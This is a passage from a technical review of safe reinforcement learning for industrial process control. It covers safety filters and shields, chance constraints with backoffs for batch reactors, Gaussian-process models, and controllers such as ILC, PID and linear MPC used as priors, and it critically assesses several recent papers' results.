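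| Critic that rates states and actions, plant-side correction | Proposed |
| Critic that rates states and actions, policy-side correction | Executed |
| Model of the plant | Executed |
| Penalty for being corrected | Both |

PPO needs the proposed action because it compares the updated policy with the policy that collected the data. For each recorded action *a* in state *s*, it calculates the ratio

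$$\rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

which is valid only if the old policy really drew *a* from its distribution. Take the policy that proposes −5 on average with a standard deviation of 2, and suppose that an update moves the average to −4.5. For a proposed action of −5, the ratio is 0.97. For the executed action of +2.5, it is 2.47, because +2.5 is far out in the tail of both distributions. PPO commonly limits the benefit of moving the ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, so a small update would look like a very large one.

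Recording the executed action teaches the agent safe behavior only when the outcome was better than expected. If the outcome was worse than expected, the update makes the executed action, +2.5, less likely and moves the average proposed action further into the unsafe range.

In *BALLAST*, Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues (2026) describe another way this mistake can harm learning. Their shield replaces a rejected action with a fixed fallback and penalizes the agent. If the record paired the fallback with the penalty, the agent would learn that the safe fallback is bad. They therefore store the proposed action with the probability the policy gave it, which keeps the ratio valid and teaches the agent which actions the shield rejects.

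They make one exception. When the shield blocks every action because a check suggests that the shield's model or the sensor data are wrong, they alert an operator and record nothing. The agent's choice does not affect this kind of block, so a penalty would only add noise to the learning.

The executed action can still play a part in algorithms with random policies. Markgraf and colleagues cite a proof by Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) that the following formula gives a correct policy update on average:

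$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi(s,a^{*})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

*J* is the expected total reward, θ denotes the policy's parameters, and Ψ is the critic's estimate of how good an action is. Ψ uses the executed action *a*\*, because that action produced the reward. The probability is that of the proposed action *a*, because the policy sampled it. Training the critic on executed actions is therefore compatible with the rule for PPO.

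TD3 needs no probability ratio, but it must update the policy using the same kind of action, proposed or executed, that its critic learns from. If the critic learns from executed actions, the algorithm must pass the policy's actions through the filter before the critic evaluates them, including the action it assumes for the next state. A critic trained only on executed actions has no data on a coolant cut of 5 points, so its estimate for that cut is arbitrary, and using that estimate to update the policy could move the policy in any direction.

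A model of the plant must learn from executed actions, because the reactor responds to the valve's actual position. In the coolant example, recording the proposed action would pair a 5-point cut with a next temperature of 370 K, although that cut would have led to 373 K. A filter using that model would then approve the cut.

Dyna-SAuR, the method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), uses both the proposed and the executed action. It learns a model of the system from data and uses that model to train a policy and a safety filter, which has to avoid both failures and regions where the model is uncertain. The records for the policy contain the proposed action and the reward minus the distance between the two actions. The records for the model contain the executed action and the original reward.

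Keeping separate records for the policy and the model also helps when the filter changes. As the model improves, Dyna-SAuR trains a less restrictive filter, which may execute a different action for the same proposal. The old policy records are then out of date, but the old model records are still correct. The method therefore starts new policy records each round and keeps the model records.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart that balances a pole and on a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the methods they compared it with, and no more than one failure per training run on the cart. A similar method without safety measures earned more reward on both tasks. The experiments tested the method as a whole, so they don't show how much the choice of stored action contributed.

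### A shielded agent on an industrial network

BALLAST reports some figures for training with the proposed action stored. Its agent changes addresses on the network that connects the controllers in a simulated water treatment plant, so that an intruder's map of the plant goes out of date. A badly timed change can delay or lose a command and leave a valve in the wrong position. The agent chooses how to shuffle the addresses and how long to wait before the next change, between two and ten minutes.

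The shield uses a neural network to forecast two tank levels and the acidity of the water. It rejects a change if the forecast, with a safety margin, goes outside the alarm limits, or if installing the change would take more than 50 milliseconds. After a rejection, the old addresses stay in place for another interval.

Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues trained the agent with PPO for a million time steps. With the shield, they recorded no violations, even early in training, when the agent explored most. An agent trained with the same settings but no shield caused up to 12 violations per episode at first and two or three later.

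The shielded agent kept proposing unsafe changes, and the shield still rejected about 10% of its proposals after the reward had levelled off. This is the intervention rate, the share of time steps at which the safety correction alters the proposed action. The researchers inferred it from the reward rather than counting rejections. Their figure fits a penalty of 10 points per rejection, which applies to forecasts outside the limits. If every rejection had instead been for slow installation, which carries a penalty of 5 points, the same reward would imply a rate of about 16%.

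The experiment is useful evidence that PPO can learn behind a shield when it stores the proposed action, but it is weaker evidence that this would work in a reactor. The shield in the experiment always has a harmless fallback, because a network can safely keep its old addresses for a few more minutes. A reactor that is already heating up may overheat if its coolant valve stays where it is.

### Does the agent become safe itself?

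An intervention rate of 10% suggests that an agent may depend on its filter even after training. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, set out to train a policy that no longer needs one. Their filter uses a control barrier function *h*, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its boundary. At each step it requires

$$h(s_{t+1})\ \ge\ \rho\,h(s_t)$$

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1, so the margin can shrink only by a limited fraction. For a reactor with a limit of 370 K, *h* could be 370 minus the temperature. With ρ = 0.8, a reactor at 360 K could warm to at most 362 K in the next step, and one at 369 K could warm to at most 369.2 K.

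Yang and colleagues train a policy in simulation with a filter that corrects unsafe actions and an extra reward term that encourages the policy to propose actions that already meet the condition. They argue that the two measures complement each other. They report that after they removed the filter, a humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed real stairs under commands that caused policies trained without their method to fail.

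These demonstrations show that a policy can learn much of what the filter enforces, but they don't establish a maximum failure rate. In the reactor experiment of Bo and colleagues, even after learning from rejected proposals, the agent still failed occasionally without the supervisor but never with it.

### What an ideal filter guarantees

Yang and colleagues also object that keeping a filter in place restricts exploration too much and may prevent an agent from discovering efficient behavior. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that an ideal filter has no such effect on final performance. Their ideal filter blocks every action that might take the plant out of its largest control invariant set, and it leaves all other actions unchanged. The core of the argument has three steps:

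1. A policy that is already safe behaves the same with the filter as without it. The best reward in the filtered plant is therefore at least as high as the reward of the best safe policy.
2. Any policy combined with the filter executes only safe actions. The combination is itself a safe policy, so it can't earn more than the best one.
3. The two rewards must therefore be equal.

A policy close to the best in the filtered plant is therefore equally close to the best safe policy, if it runs through the same filter. The proof also shows that an algorithm guaranteed to converge in an ordinary problem of this type still converges when the filter is added.

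The theorem is consistent with the findings on action aliasing, because it concerns the reward an agent can eventually reach, while aliasing affects how easily a particular algorithm reaches it. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the policy will be safe without the filter. In the coolant example, if +2.5 is the best safe action, a policy that always proposes −5 is optimal as long as the filter is present. Without the filter, the same policy would heat the reactor to 373 K. With the filter, it earns the same ordinary reward as a policy that proposes +2.5, so the agent has an incentive to propose safe actions only if the designer adds a penalty or a safety reward.

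The proof makes several other assumptions that a plant may not meet:

- **Starting states:** every training run must start in the safe set.
- **A constant plant:** the plant's response to an action must not change over time. Deposits on a cooling jacket break this assumption.
- **A perfect filter:** the filter must allow every safe action. Real filters include margins for model error, which may exclude the most profitable operating point, as in the reactor of Bo and colleagues.
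- **A constant filter:** the filter must not change during training. A shield or filter that becomes less restrictive as data arrive doesn't meet this condition until it stops changing.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or circle at speed without hitting walls or obstacles. Before each action, one of their filters simulated the action followed by a fallback manoeuvre and checked that the car could still reach a known safe state. It allowed no violations in five training runs on either task. The filtered agent matched the final reward of an unfiltered agent on the goal task, and it learned faster and reached a higher final reward on the circling task. The researchers suggest that circling rewards high speed near the walls, so the filter removed many useless attempts.

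A filter that relied only on a learnt estimate of safety allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred without a filter. The successful filter depended on a car being safe at rest. A reactor has no equally simple safe state, because its contents can keep reacting and heating up after the feed stops.

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) take the opposite approach to Yang and colleagues by making the filter a permanent part of the policy. They first train a backup policy that returns the system to a small region where a simple controller is known to be safe. They then train the main policy through a policy-side filter, which allows only actions that leave this return possible. They report complete safety and better performance than competing methods on robotic tasks with up to ten state variables. They also prove that the filter doesn't limit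 which safe policies the network can represent, but training may still not find the best one because the filter still produces the zeros described above.

The main reasons Yang and colleagues give for removing the filter are specific to robots, which have to react quickly with limited computing power and noisy estimates of their own position. Most process plants have more time. Even the worst-case check used by Bo and colleagues fitted easily between two decisions, so computing time was no reason to switch it off. If a sensor failure disables the filter, a backup controller should take over the plant. Otherwise, an agent that makes 100 decisions an hour with an intervention rate of only 1% would execute an unsafe action about once an hour.

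## Batch reactors: keeping violations below a stated probability

The safety filters described so far need a plant model with a known maximum error, which engineers often lack for a batch reactor. In a batch process, operators load the vessel, run the reaction for hours or days and collect the product at the end. In a semi-batch process, they also feed in reactant along the way. A four-hour batch yields only one final result. Temperature and composition change throughout the batch, so little of what the agent learns about the first hour applies to the last. For a new product, there may be no past batches to learn from.

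Designers of learning controllers for these processes therefore often replace the guarantee at every step with a chance constraint, a form of statistical safety that allows a small, stated probability of violation.

### One probability for the whole batch

Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, write the requirement as

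$$P\big(x_t\in X_t\ \text{for all } t=0,\dots,t_f\big)\ \ge\ 1-\omega$$

Here *x*ₜ is the state at step *t*, *X*ₜ is the set of states within all the limits, *t*_f is the last step and ω is the accepted risk. This is a joint chance constraint, because the probability covers every limit and every step of the batch together. With ω = 0.01, at least 99 batches in 100 must finish without any violation.

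Applying the same 99% to each step separately gives a much weaker guarantee. Over 20 steps, if violations at different steps are independent, the chance of a batch with no violations is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If no two violations fall in the same batch, the chance is 80%. It reaches 99% only if the violations all fall in the same 1% of batches. To be sure of 99% for the whole batch without knowing how violations are related, a designer can divide the 1% risk by 20 and allow 0.05% per step.

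### A model that estimates its own uncertainty

An agent can't keep the risk of a violation below 1% without an estimate of how wrong its predictions may be. A Gaussian process provides one by returning a standard deviation along with the mean, whereas an ordinary neural network returns a single number. The standard deviation grows with distance from the data. Savage, Zhang and colleagues used this property in *Model-free safe reinforcement learning for chemical processes using Gaussian processes* to train an agent with very few batches.

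A Gaussian process starts from an assumption about how similar the results of two inputs *x* and *x*′ should be:

$$k(x,x')=\sigma_f^2\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2l^2}\right)$$

The length scale *l* sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance, and σ_f is the standard deviation of the prediction where there are no data. With a single noise-free measurement *y* at *x*₁, the prediction at *x* is

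$$\mu=\rho\,y\qquad \sigma=\sigma_f\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\qquad \rho=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x_1)^2}{2l^2}\right)$$

Suppose an engineer has run one batch with the heat exchanger at 350 K. The table gives the uncertainty at other settings as a share of σ_f.

| Distance from the tested setting | Uncertainty if *l* = 20 K | Uncertainty if *l* = 10 K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 K | 0% | 0% |
| 10 K | 47% | 80% |
| 20 K | 80% | 99% |
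| 40 K | 99% | 100% |

With more measurements, the same calculation uses matrices and weighs each measurement by its similarity to the new input.

### A hundred batches in a simulated reactor

Savage and colleagues simulated a semi-batch reactor in which A reacts to form B and B reacts to form the product C. Ten times, at 24-minute intervals, the agent sets the temperature of the heat exchanger (298 to 500 K) and the inflow of A (0 to 270 litres an hour). The goal is to have as much C as possible after four hours. The reactor must stay below 420 K and hold less than 800 litres. It starts with 100 litres, so an average inflow above 175 litres an hour would overfill it.

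For each of the ten steps, one Gaussian process estimates *Q*, the future reward of an action. Two more estimate *G*₁ and *G*₂, the amounts by which the temperature and volume will exceed their limits. The agent chooses the action *u* that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[Q]+\beta\,\sigma[Q]-w\sum_{i=1}^{2}\max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}[G_i]+\sigma[G_i]\big)$$

The term βσ[*Q*] favours actions with uncertain rewards, so the agent explores without choosing actions at random. The last term discourages actions whose safety is uncertain, since it adds one standard deviation to the predicted excess before comparing it with the limit. The following invented example, with β = 1, shows how the terms trade off.

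| Inflow | Predicted product | Predicted peak, relative to the limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested before | 50 ± 2 | −12 ± 3 K | 52 |
| Untested | 45 ± 10 | −5 ± 8 K | 55 − 3*w* |

Without the safety term, the agent would try the new inflow because it might yield more. One standard deviation above its predicted peak temperature is 3 K over the limit, so the agent avoids it if *w* is greater than 1 and tries it if *w* is smaller. The safety term is therefore still a penalty, but the agent incurs it for a *predicted* violation, without having to overheat the reactor first.

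One standard deviation is also a small margin. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a prediction that just passes the test has a 16% chance of exceeding the limit. Reducing that to 1% would take a margin of 2.33 standard deviations.

The researchers first ran 20 simulated batches with actions spread evenly over the permitted ranges, then let the agent learn for 100 more. On a single real reactor the 100 batches would take 16 to 17 days. The calculations took 35 minutes on a laptop. The agent found an effective policy without being given any equations for the process. The researchers also claim that a neural network would have needed far more batches, but they leave a direct comparison to future work.

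The safety results are weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that the method satisfies the constraints throughout learning. Savage and colleagues report the average and spread of the last 50 batches. The volume stayed within its limit, but the average temperature rose slightly above its 420 K limit near the end of the batch. If the temperatures were spread symmetrically around that average, more than half of these batches broke the limit. The researchers expect better tuning to remove this small excess.

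Savage and colleagues give no count of violations in the first 50 learning batches, when the agent had the least data. The 20 initial batches had no protection against violations. If each inflow rate was equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, about one initial batch in 20 would have overfilled the vessel, not counting any that overheated. They suggest that a working plant could use its historical data instead of running these initial batches, but a new process has no such data.

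### Tightening the limits with backoffs

The single standard deviation in this method is a backoff, a margin by which a controller tightens a limit. With a backoff of 5 K, the agent plans as if a 420 K limit were 415 K. Savage and colleagues took the idea from versions of MPC designed for random disturbances. Pan and colleagues use simulation to choose a backoff that makes violations occur at the rate the designer has accepted.

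Their agent uses two kinds of neural network. The first estimates the future reward *Q* of each action. The second, one for each limit, estimates the worst violation still to come in the batch:

$$\hat g_{j,t}=\max_{t'\ge t}\ g_{j,t'}$$

where *g* is the amount by which the process exceeds limit *j*, negative if it stays below. The researchers call this quantity an oracle. Unlike the gas turbine's safety function, it describes what happens if the agent, not a backup controller, chooses the later actions. The agent then solves

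$$\max_u\ Q(x,u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G_j(x,u)+b_j\le 0\ \text{ for every limit } j$$

where *G*ⱼ is the network's estimate of the oracle and *b*ⱼ is the backoff. After training, the researchers tune the backoffs as follows:

1. They simulate 1,000 batches with the current backoffs, drawing new values for the uncertain parts of the process each time.
2. They count the share of batches that respect each limit.
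3. If the share differs from 1 − ω, they adjust the backoffs with Broyden's method, a standard procedure for solving equations by repeated correction, and simulate again.

The aim is the smallest backoff that meets the target, because a larger one would sacrifice product for no required gain in safety.

### Two case studies

In the first case study, a microorganism produces phycocyanin, a blue pigment used in food and cosmetics. The agent sets the light intensity and the nitrate feed every 20 hours for ten days. Nitrate must stay below 800 mg per litre, and the ratio of pigment to biomass must not exceed 11 mg per gram. The starting concentrations and three model parameters vary randomly between batches.

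The second case uses almost the same reactor as Savage and colleagues did, with the same limits of 420 K and 800 litres. Pan and colleagues accepted a 10% risk here instead of 1% because the limits were harder to meet. Each case also includes MPC that plans with the average values of the uncertain parameters.

| Process | Controller | Batches with a violation | Product at the end (paper's units) |
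|---|---|---|---|
| Phycocyanin | Agent without backoffs | 82% | 0.169 |
| Phycocyanin | Agent with backoffs | 1% | 0.166 |
| Phycocyanin | MPC | 53% | 0.168 |
| Reactor | Agent without backoffs | 44% | 680 |
| Reactor | Agent with backoffs | 9% | 532 |
| Reactor | MPC | 66% | 714 |

Backoffs reduced the first process's product by less than 2% and the second's by about 22%. Even with backoffs, a reactor running six batches a day with a 9% violation rate would exceed 420 K about once every two days. That could be acceptable only if 420 K were an operating limit well below the temperature at which the reactor becomes dangerous.

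The comparison with MPC is weak evidence about the merits of reinforcement learning, because this MPC had no margin. When its plan ran along a limit, random variation pushed many batches over that limit. An engineer could add backoffs to MPC too.

The tuning also does not strictly enforce a joint constraint. In *Constrained Q-Learning for Batch Process Optimization*, a shorter account of the first case study, Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues explain that they adjusted the backoff for each limit separately for simplicity. If each of two limits has a 1% risk of being broken, the risk of breaking at least one can be as high as 2%. The nitrate limit was never broken in the test, so the total stayed at 1%.

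All of this training took place in simulation and would be unacceptable in a plant. At the start, the agent chose 99% of its actions at random, without checking them against any limit. For the other actions, the backoffs were negative, so the agent could plan for nitrate levels of up to 1,300 mg per litre. The training program then gradually restored the true limit. The reported settings also amount to 200,000 simulated batches, which would take about 5,500 years in one real vessel. Backoffs of this kind therefore limit violations by a finished policy but do not protect a plant where an agent starts learning from scratch.

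### When the stated probability is wrong

A stated probability of 99% is reliable only if the uncertainty estimate behind it is accurate. Suppose that the peak temperature varies between simulated batches with a standard deviation of 4 K. To keep the risk of exceeding the temperature limit at 1%, the average peak must be 9.3 K below that limit. The table shows what would happen in a real reactor that differs slightly from the simulation, assuming normal distributions.

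| Actual standard deviation | Actual average peak | Batches over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 K | as simulated | 1.0% |
| 6 K | as simulated | 6.1% |
| 4 K | 3 K higher | 5.7% |
| 6 K | 3 K higher | 14.7% |

Pan and colleagues tested their backoffs on batches drawn from the same distributions used to tune them, so their results correspond to the first row. They expect the agent to keep learning in the real plant and so correct for differences from the model, but it would have to operate with the wrong backoffs until it had enough data to revise them.

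Gaussian processes have a similar weakness. Savage and colleagues fit the length scale to the data, and 20 batches may not be enough to find it. If the fitted value is 20 K when the correct one is 10 K, the model's uncertainty at a distance of 10 K is 47% when it should be 80%. The formula also assumes that the result changes about equally smoothly everywhere. A reactor can violate this assumption close to thermal runaway, where it matters most, because a small change in cooling has a much larger effect there than elsewhere. A model fitted to data from calm batches would then underestimate the uncertainty for dangerous ones.

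To show in the plant, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of batches break a limit, an engineer would need 299 consecutive batches without a violation. That would take 50 days for the four-hour reactor and more than eight years for the phycocyanin process. The same statistics apply to simulated tests. Pan and colleagues measured their 1% on 400 batches, so it represents about four violations, and the true rate in the simulation could be from about 0.3% to 2.5%. To account for this sampling error, their paper proposes tuning the backoffs against a cautious lower estimate of the success rate. Running more simulated batches would also narrow the range, but neither step corrects errors in the model itself.

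### Adding a backup controller

Another response is to give the agent a safe region to return to whenever the model's predictions are uncertain. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines a backup controller with Gaussian processes that learn how the system moves from one state to the next. Engineers must supply the controller and a control invariant set in which it is known to keep the system.

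Before each action, the shield predicts the states that would result from taking the agent's action and then running the backup controller for *N* steps. It represents each predicted state as an ellipsoid that widens with the model's uncertainty. The shield executes the agent's action only if every ellipsoid lies within the limits and the last one lies inside the invariant set. Otherwise the backup controller acts. The agent therefore starts with little freedom and gains more as accumulating data reduce the model's uncertainty.

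The method divides the accepted risk among the steps, as in the 20-step example. On a simulated hopping robot, allowing a risk of 0.01% at each of 1,000 steps limited the total risk to 10%. The shield calculates the ellipsoids directly because estimating such small risks by sampling is slow. Showing with 99% confidence that the risk is below 0.01% takes about 46,000 simulated continuations per decision.

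Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and steering around obstacles. At the end of training, it allowed no violations in any of the five runs on each task. Temporary violations did occur early in training because the Gaussian processes were not yet well calibrated. The proof assumes good calibration, so it doesn't cover this period. The backup controller reduces how much the agent depends on the model, but the shield still uses the model to determine when the backup controller must take over.

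For the hopping robot, which has 11 state variables, the shield intervened at every step, so the robot was safe only because the agent never controlled it. The researchers attribute this to the quality of the backup controller and its small invariant set.

None of the tasks was a chemical process, and the method would be awkward to apply to a batch reactor because it builds its invariant set around a steady state, while the reactor's contents keep changing until the reaction ends. In the reactor of Savage and colleagues, an obvious backup would be to stop the feed and set the heat exchanger to its lowest temperature. The volume would immediately stop rising, but the temperature could still climb if too much unreacted A had built up, so engineers would have to work out how much A the cooling can handle.

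### Keeping safety independent of the model

*Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control* (Garg, Silvas and Willems, 2025) avoids the calibration problem by using the Gaussian process only to estimate reward. A barrier function, which rises steeply as the system approaches its limit, handles safety. The agent adjusts one temperature setpoint of the heat pump that cools a battery electric vehicle's cabin, aiming to make the pump as efficient as possible while keeping the refrigerant pressure below 21 bar.

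The agent starts from a setpoint known to be safe and moves it by 0.5 °C in each direction to find out which way the pressure rises. It then tries settings where the reward is uncertain but might be high. When it moves beyond the range it has already tested, towards the limit, the step size is

$$\Delta a=\frac{30}{B}$$

where *B* is the value of the barrier function. Exploration stops when *B* reaches 170, about 1 bar below the limit, and by then the steps have shrunk to less than 0.2 °C. If the Gaussian process is wrong, the agent may waste experiments or miss the best setting, but it still approaches the limit in small steps.

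In simulation, the agent needed 18 experiments and 1.5 hours, with no violation. It settled at 23.7 °C, while the best setting was 24 °C, just inside the 1-bar margin. Random exploration took 25 experiments and exploration guided by uncertainty alone took 22, and both broke the pressure limit. Garg and colleagues then ran their method on a real vehicle on a test bench, under two pressure limits. It violated neither and came within 2% of the best achievable reward.

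Unlike the other methods in this section, this one was tested on physical equipment, but the problem was much easier than controlling a batch reactor. The agent adjusted only one setpoint, raising it always moved the pressure in the same direction, and an existing controller brought the pump to a steady state after each change. The agent could wait about five minutes and read the pressure before choosing the next step. During a batch there is no steady state to wait for. Engineers could apply the same rule from one batch to the next, changing the recipe slightly each time and taking smaller steps as the peak temperature approached its limit. They would still need a safe starting recipe and a margin large enough to cover random variation between batches.

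## Starting from a controller that already works

Most plants already run under a PID controller, MPC or a written recipe. An agent that starts from one of these can propose sensible actions from its first step, which leaves a shield or filter with less to correct. This starting point is a safety prior, meaning safety knowledge that the agent receives before it learns. A plant model or a conservative policy can also be one.

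In the earlier coolant example, a safe proposal had to raise the coolant flow by at least 2.5 percentage points. An agent that picked any change between −10 and +10 points at random would make an unsafe proposal 62.5% of the time. If it instead started from a controller that recommends +6 points and explored with random noise of standard deviation 2 points, 4% of its proposals would be unsafe. At 100 decisions an hour, that means about four corrections an hour instead of 62.

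### A controller that improves from batch to batch

*Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Lin, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) takes its prior from iterative learning control (ILC), an established method that uses measurements from one batch to improve the recipe for the next. ILC works because many disturbances repeat. If the cooling water arrives 5 K colder than planned in every batch, it causes a similar error at the same point each time, and the controller can compensate in advance.

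Their ILC controller predicts the next batch from the last one:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\Psi\,\Delta u_{k+1}+\text{noise}$$

Here *x*ₖ contains every temperature and concentration at every step of batch *k*. Δ*u* is the change in the sequence of control actions, and the matrix Ψ gives the effect of each change on each later step. The cold water does not appear in the equation because its effect is already in *x*ₖ. Only disturbances that differ between batches remain, as noise.

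A Kalman filter estimates *x*ₖ by weighting the prediction and the measurements according to their reliability. If the model predicts 350 K with a variance of 4 and the thermometer reads 352 K with a variance of 1, the filter moves four-fifths of the way to the reading and estimates 351.6 K. A second ILC controller updates the estimate at every step within the batch and recalculates the remaining actions to handle disturbances that don't repeat.

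### Imitation before contact with the plant

The agent first learns to copy this controller offline, using a linear model of the process. Each training step has four parts:

1. The ILC controller calculates an action for the estimated state.
2. The model carries out that action and moves to the next state.
3. The agent proposes its own action for the original state, but nothing carries it out, even in the simulation.
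4. The agent receives the reward −|*u*_ILC − *a*|, where *u*_ILC is the controller's action and *a* is its own.

The agent can therefore propose wild actions without affecting the plant. But it practises only in states that the ILC controller reaches. Once the agent controls the plant, its small errors can lead to states it has never seen, where it may imitate the controller poorly.

### Handing over control

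When training moves to the plant, the old controller therefore keeps working beside the agent. The plant receives a weighted average of their actions:

$$u=\theta\,u_{\text{ILC}}+(1-\theta)\,a\qquad \theta=\big(1-e^{-1.1\,|a-u_{\text{ILC}}|}\big)\,\frac{K-k}{K}$$

The weight θ is the ILC controller's share. Its first factor is close to one when the two controllers disagree strongly and zero when they agree. The second falls steadily with the batch number *k* and reaches zero at batch *K*, which Lin and colleagues set to 1,000.

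In their test, the action is the flow of cooling water, between 0 and 10 litres a second. The table shows how far the executed flow is from the ILC controller's choice, calculated from the formula.

| Agent's departure (L/s) | Executed in batch 1 | Executed in batch 500 | Executed in batch 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.11 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 2.51 | 4.50 |

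In the first batch, the agent's proposal can change the flow by at most about 0.33 litres a second, so the protection is strongest when the agent is least reliable. By batch 500, about half of a 5-litre error gets through. The second factor falls whether or not the agent has improved, so an agent that has learnt nothing still gets full control at batch 1,000. Lin and colleagues include this factor to stop the agent from relying on the older controller. A plant owner could instead make the handover depend on the agent's recent performance.

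The blend also produces action aliasing, in which different actions have the same effect. In the first batch, departures of 0.5 and 1.5 litres a second from the ILC controller both change the executed flow by 0.29. The online reward distinguishes them because it still includes a penalty for such departures. Another part of the reward depends on how closely the process follows a reference trajectory, from 300 points for an error below 0.05 to −100 for an error of 5 or more.

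### The test on a simulated batch reactor

Lin and colleagues tested the method on one simulated process, an exothermic reaction in which A turns into the product B, which then turns into an unwanted by-product. Each one-hour batch had 40 decisions, one every 90 seconds, and the temperature had to stay between 298 and 378 K. The cooling water entered at 318 K instead of the planned 323 K, and the simulation added random disturbances and measurement noise. The concentrations could be measured only at the end of the batch.

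Lin and colleagues compared the pre-trained agent with PPO trained from scratch with the same settings. The pre-trained agent followed the reference trajectory fairly well from its first online batch, while ordinary PPO performed poorly early on and never overtook it. They show these results as error curves and don't give the size of the early errors or the number of batches that left the temperature range. The evidence for safer early training is therefore indirect and relies on the assumption that an agent that stays close to a good trajectory usually stays within the limits.

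The experiment also lacks a comparison with the ILC controller on its own. That controller determines almost everything in the early batches, so good performance there is little evidence of the agent's ability. The error curves also don't establish that the finished agent controls the reactor better than the method it replaced. At one hour per batch, the handover would take about 42 days of continuous production, and an owner would want to know what the plant gains from it.

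### A PID controller inside the policy

Instead of imitating a controller, an agent can have one built into its policy. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024), a neural network chooses the settings of a PID controller, and the controller calculates the action:

$$u=u_{\text{ss}}+K_P\,e+K_I\sum e\,\Delta t+K_D\,\dot e$$

Here *u*ₛₛ is the usual action at the setpoint, *e* is the error and *ė* is its rate of change. The network can adjust the three gains *K* as conditions change, which an ordinary PID controller with fixed gains can't do.

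With this structure, even an untrained agent responds in a sensible direction. Suppose a reactor is 2 K too hot, and the agent can choose a proportional gain between 1 and 5 percentage points of coolant per kelvin. Whatever gain it chooses, the proportional term adds between 2 and 10 percentage points of coolant. Too high a gain can still make the temperature oscillate, so the designer has to choose the range carefully.

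In a simulated stirred-tank reactor, the method was reportedly more robust to disturbances that the agent could not observe during training. Lin and colleagues object that the controller's structure is fixed in advance and suits noisy batch processes poorly, because the derivative term amplifies noise. For example, a measurement error of 0.1 K between readings one second apart looks like a temperature change of 6 K a minute.

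### Networks that start as a known control law

*Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (Braniff and Tian, 2025) starts from MPC. When the plant model is linear and the cost quadratic, engineers can solve the MPC problem in advance for every state. The solution divides the states into regions, each with its own linear formula for the action. A YANN is a neural network whose weights reproduce these formulas exactly, so it starts out taking the same actions as linear MPC.

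A purely linear control law can't capture the behavior of a nonlinear reactor, so Braniff and Tian add trainable layers. These start with pairs of opposite weights that cancel out, so they contribute nothing until the first training update breaks the symmetry. The network can then depart from the linear law.

They initialise the critic in the same way, with the exact future cost of each action in the linear model. An arbitrary critic could soon make a good policy worse, because the first updates would follow the critic's errors. The pre-training used by Lin and colleagues helps less here because it rewards only imitation, so a critic trained on it would have to learn the value of following the reference trajectory after going online.

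Braniff and Tian also remove the exploration noise. They tested the method on a simulated reactor based on a real accident, in which a side reaction can cause thermal runaway above 480 K, only 5 K above the normal operating temperature. They compared it with two runs of DDPG, TD3's predecessor, one starting from a good random policy and the other from a poor one. Training lasted 50 episodes, and an episode ended if the temperature passed the 480 K limit.

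| Starting policy | Training violations | Average test cost before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, good | 1 | 800 | 664 |
| Random, poor | 9 | over 30,000 | 604 |
| YANN | 0 | 94 | 92 |

Before training, the YANN agent performed far better than either of the other agents did after training. Training reduced its cost by only about 2% and made four of the ten test episodes slightly worse, so almost all the benefit in this test came from linear MPC. Training helped more on a simulated pendulum, where the linear law failed from two of ten starting positions. It cut the cost of those two episodes from about 1,350 to 127 and left the others nearly unchanged.

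Braniff and Tian expect the policy to perform no worse than linear MPC, but they describe this expectation as heuristic and keep the updates small to support it. The guarantees of linear MPC apply to the linear model, and one training run without violations is limited evidence about the nonlinear reactor.

### Learning only the settings of a recipe

A batch recipe is a sequence of instructions, such as raising the feed at a certain rate until the vessel holds a certain mass. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, keep the instructions and let the agent choose only their numerical settings. The recipe for their simulated polymerisation reactor has three phases and 14 settings, including feed rates, temperature setpoints and controller gains. At the start of each phase, the agent chooses the settings for that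 phase based on the reactor's state, and PID controllers then run the phase.

The agent makes 14 decisions per batch, whereas the MPC used for comparison makes one every 30 seconds. Operators can also read the result as an ordinary recipe. Brandner and Lucia argue that the recipe should be safe as long as each setting stays within a range that experts have approved. The experts must consider combinations of settings when approving these ranges, because a high feed rate and a high temperature might each be safe alone but dangerous together.

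They trained agents for three different goals and tested each on 50 batches. The best agent for each goal caused no violations and finished on average more than an hour sooner than a fixed, manually tuned recipe. They also trained 288 agents to control the reactor directly. Only 58 of these completed all 50 batches, and only two of those broke limits in less than 5% of the observed states. The better of the two broke limits in 1.54% of states, about six violations per batch, and was slower than the fixed recipe.

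These results are for finished policies and don't include violations during training. The recipe agents needed up to 40,000 training iterations to converge. If each iteration is one decision, that is nearly 2,900 batches, so this training should still be done in a simulator. But the narrower task made a safe policy much easier to find.

### An earlier approach on the Tennessee Eastman plant

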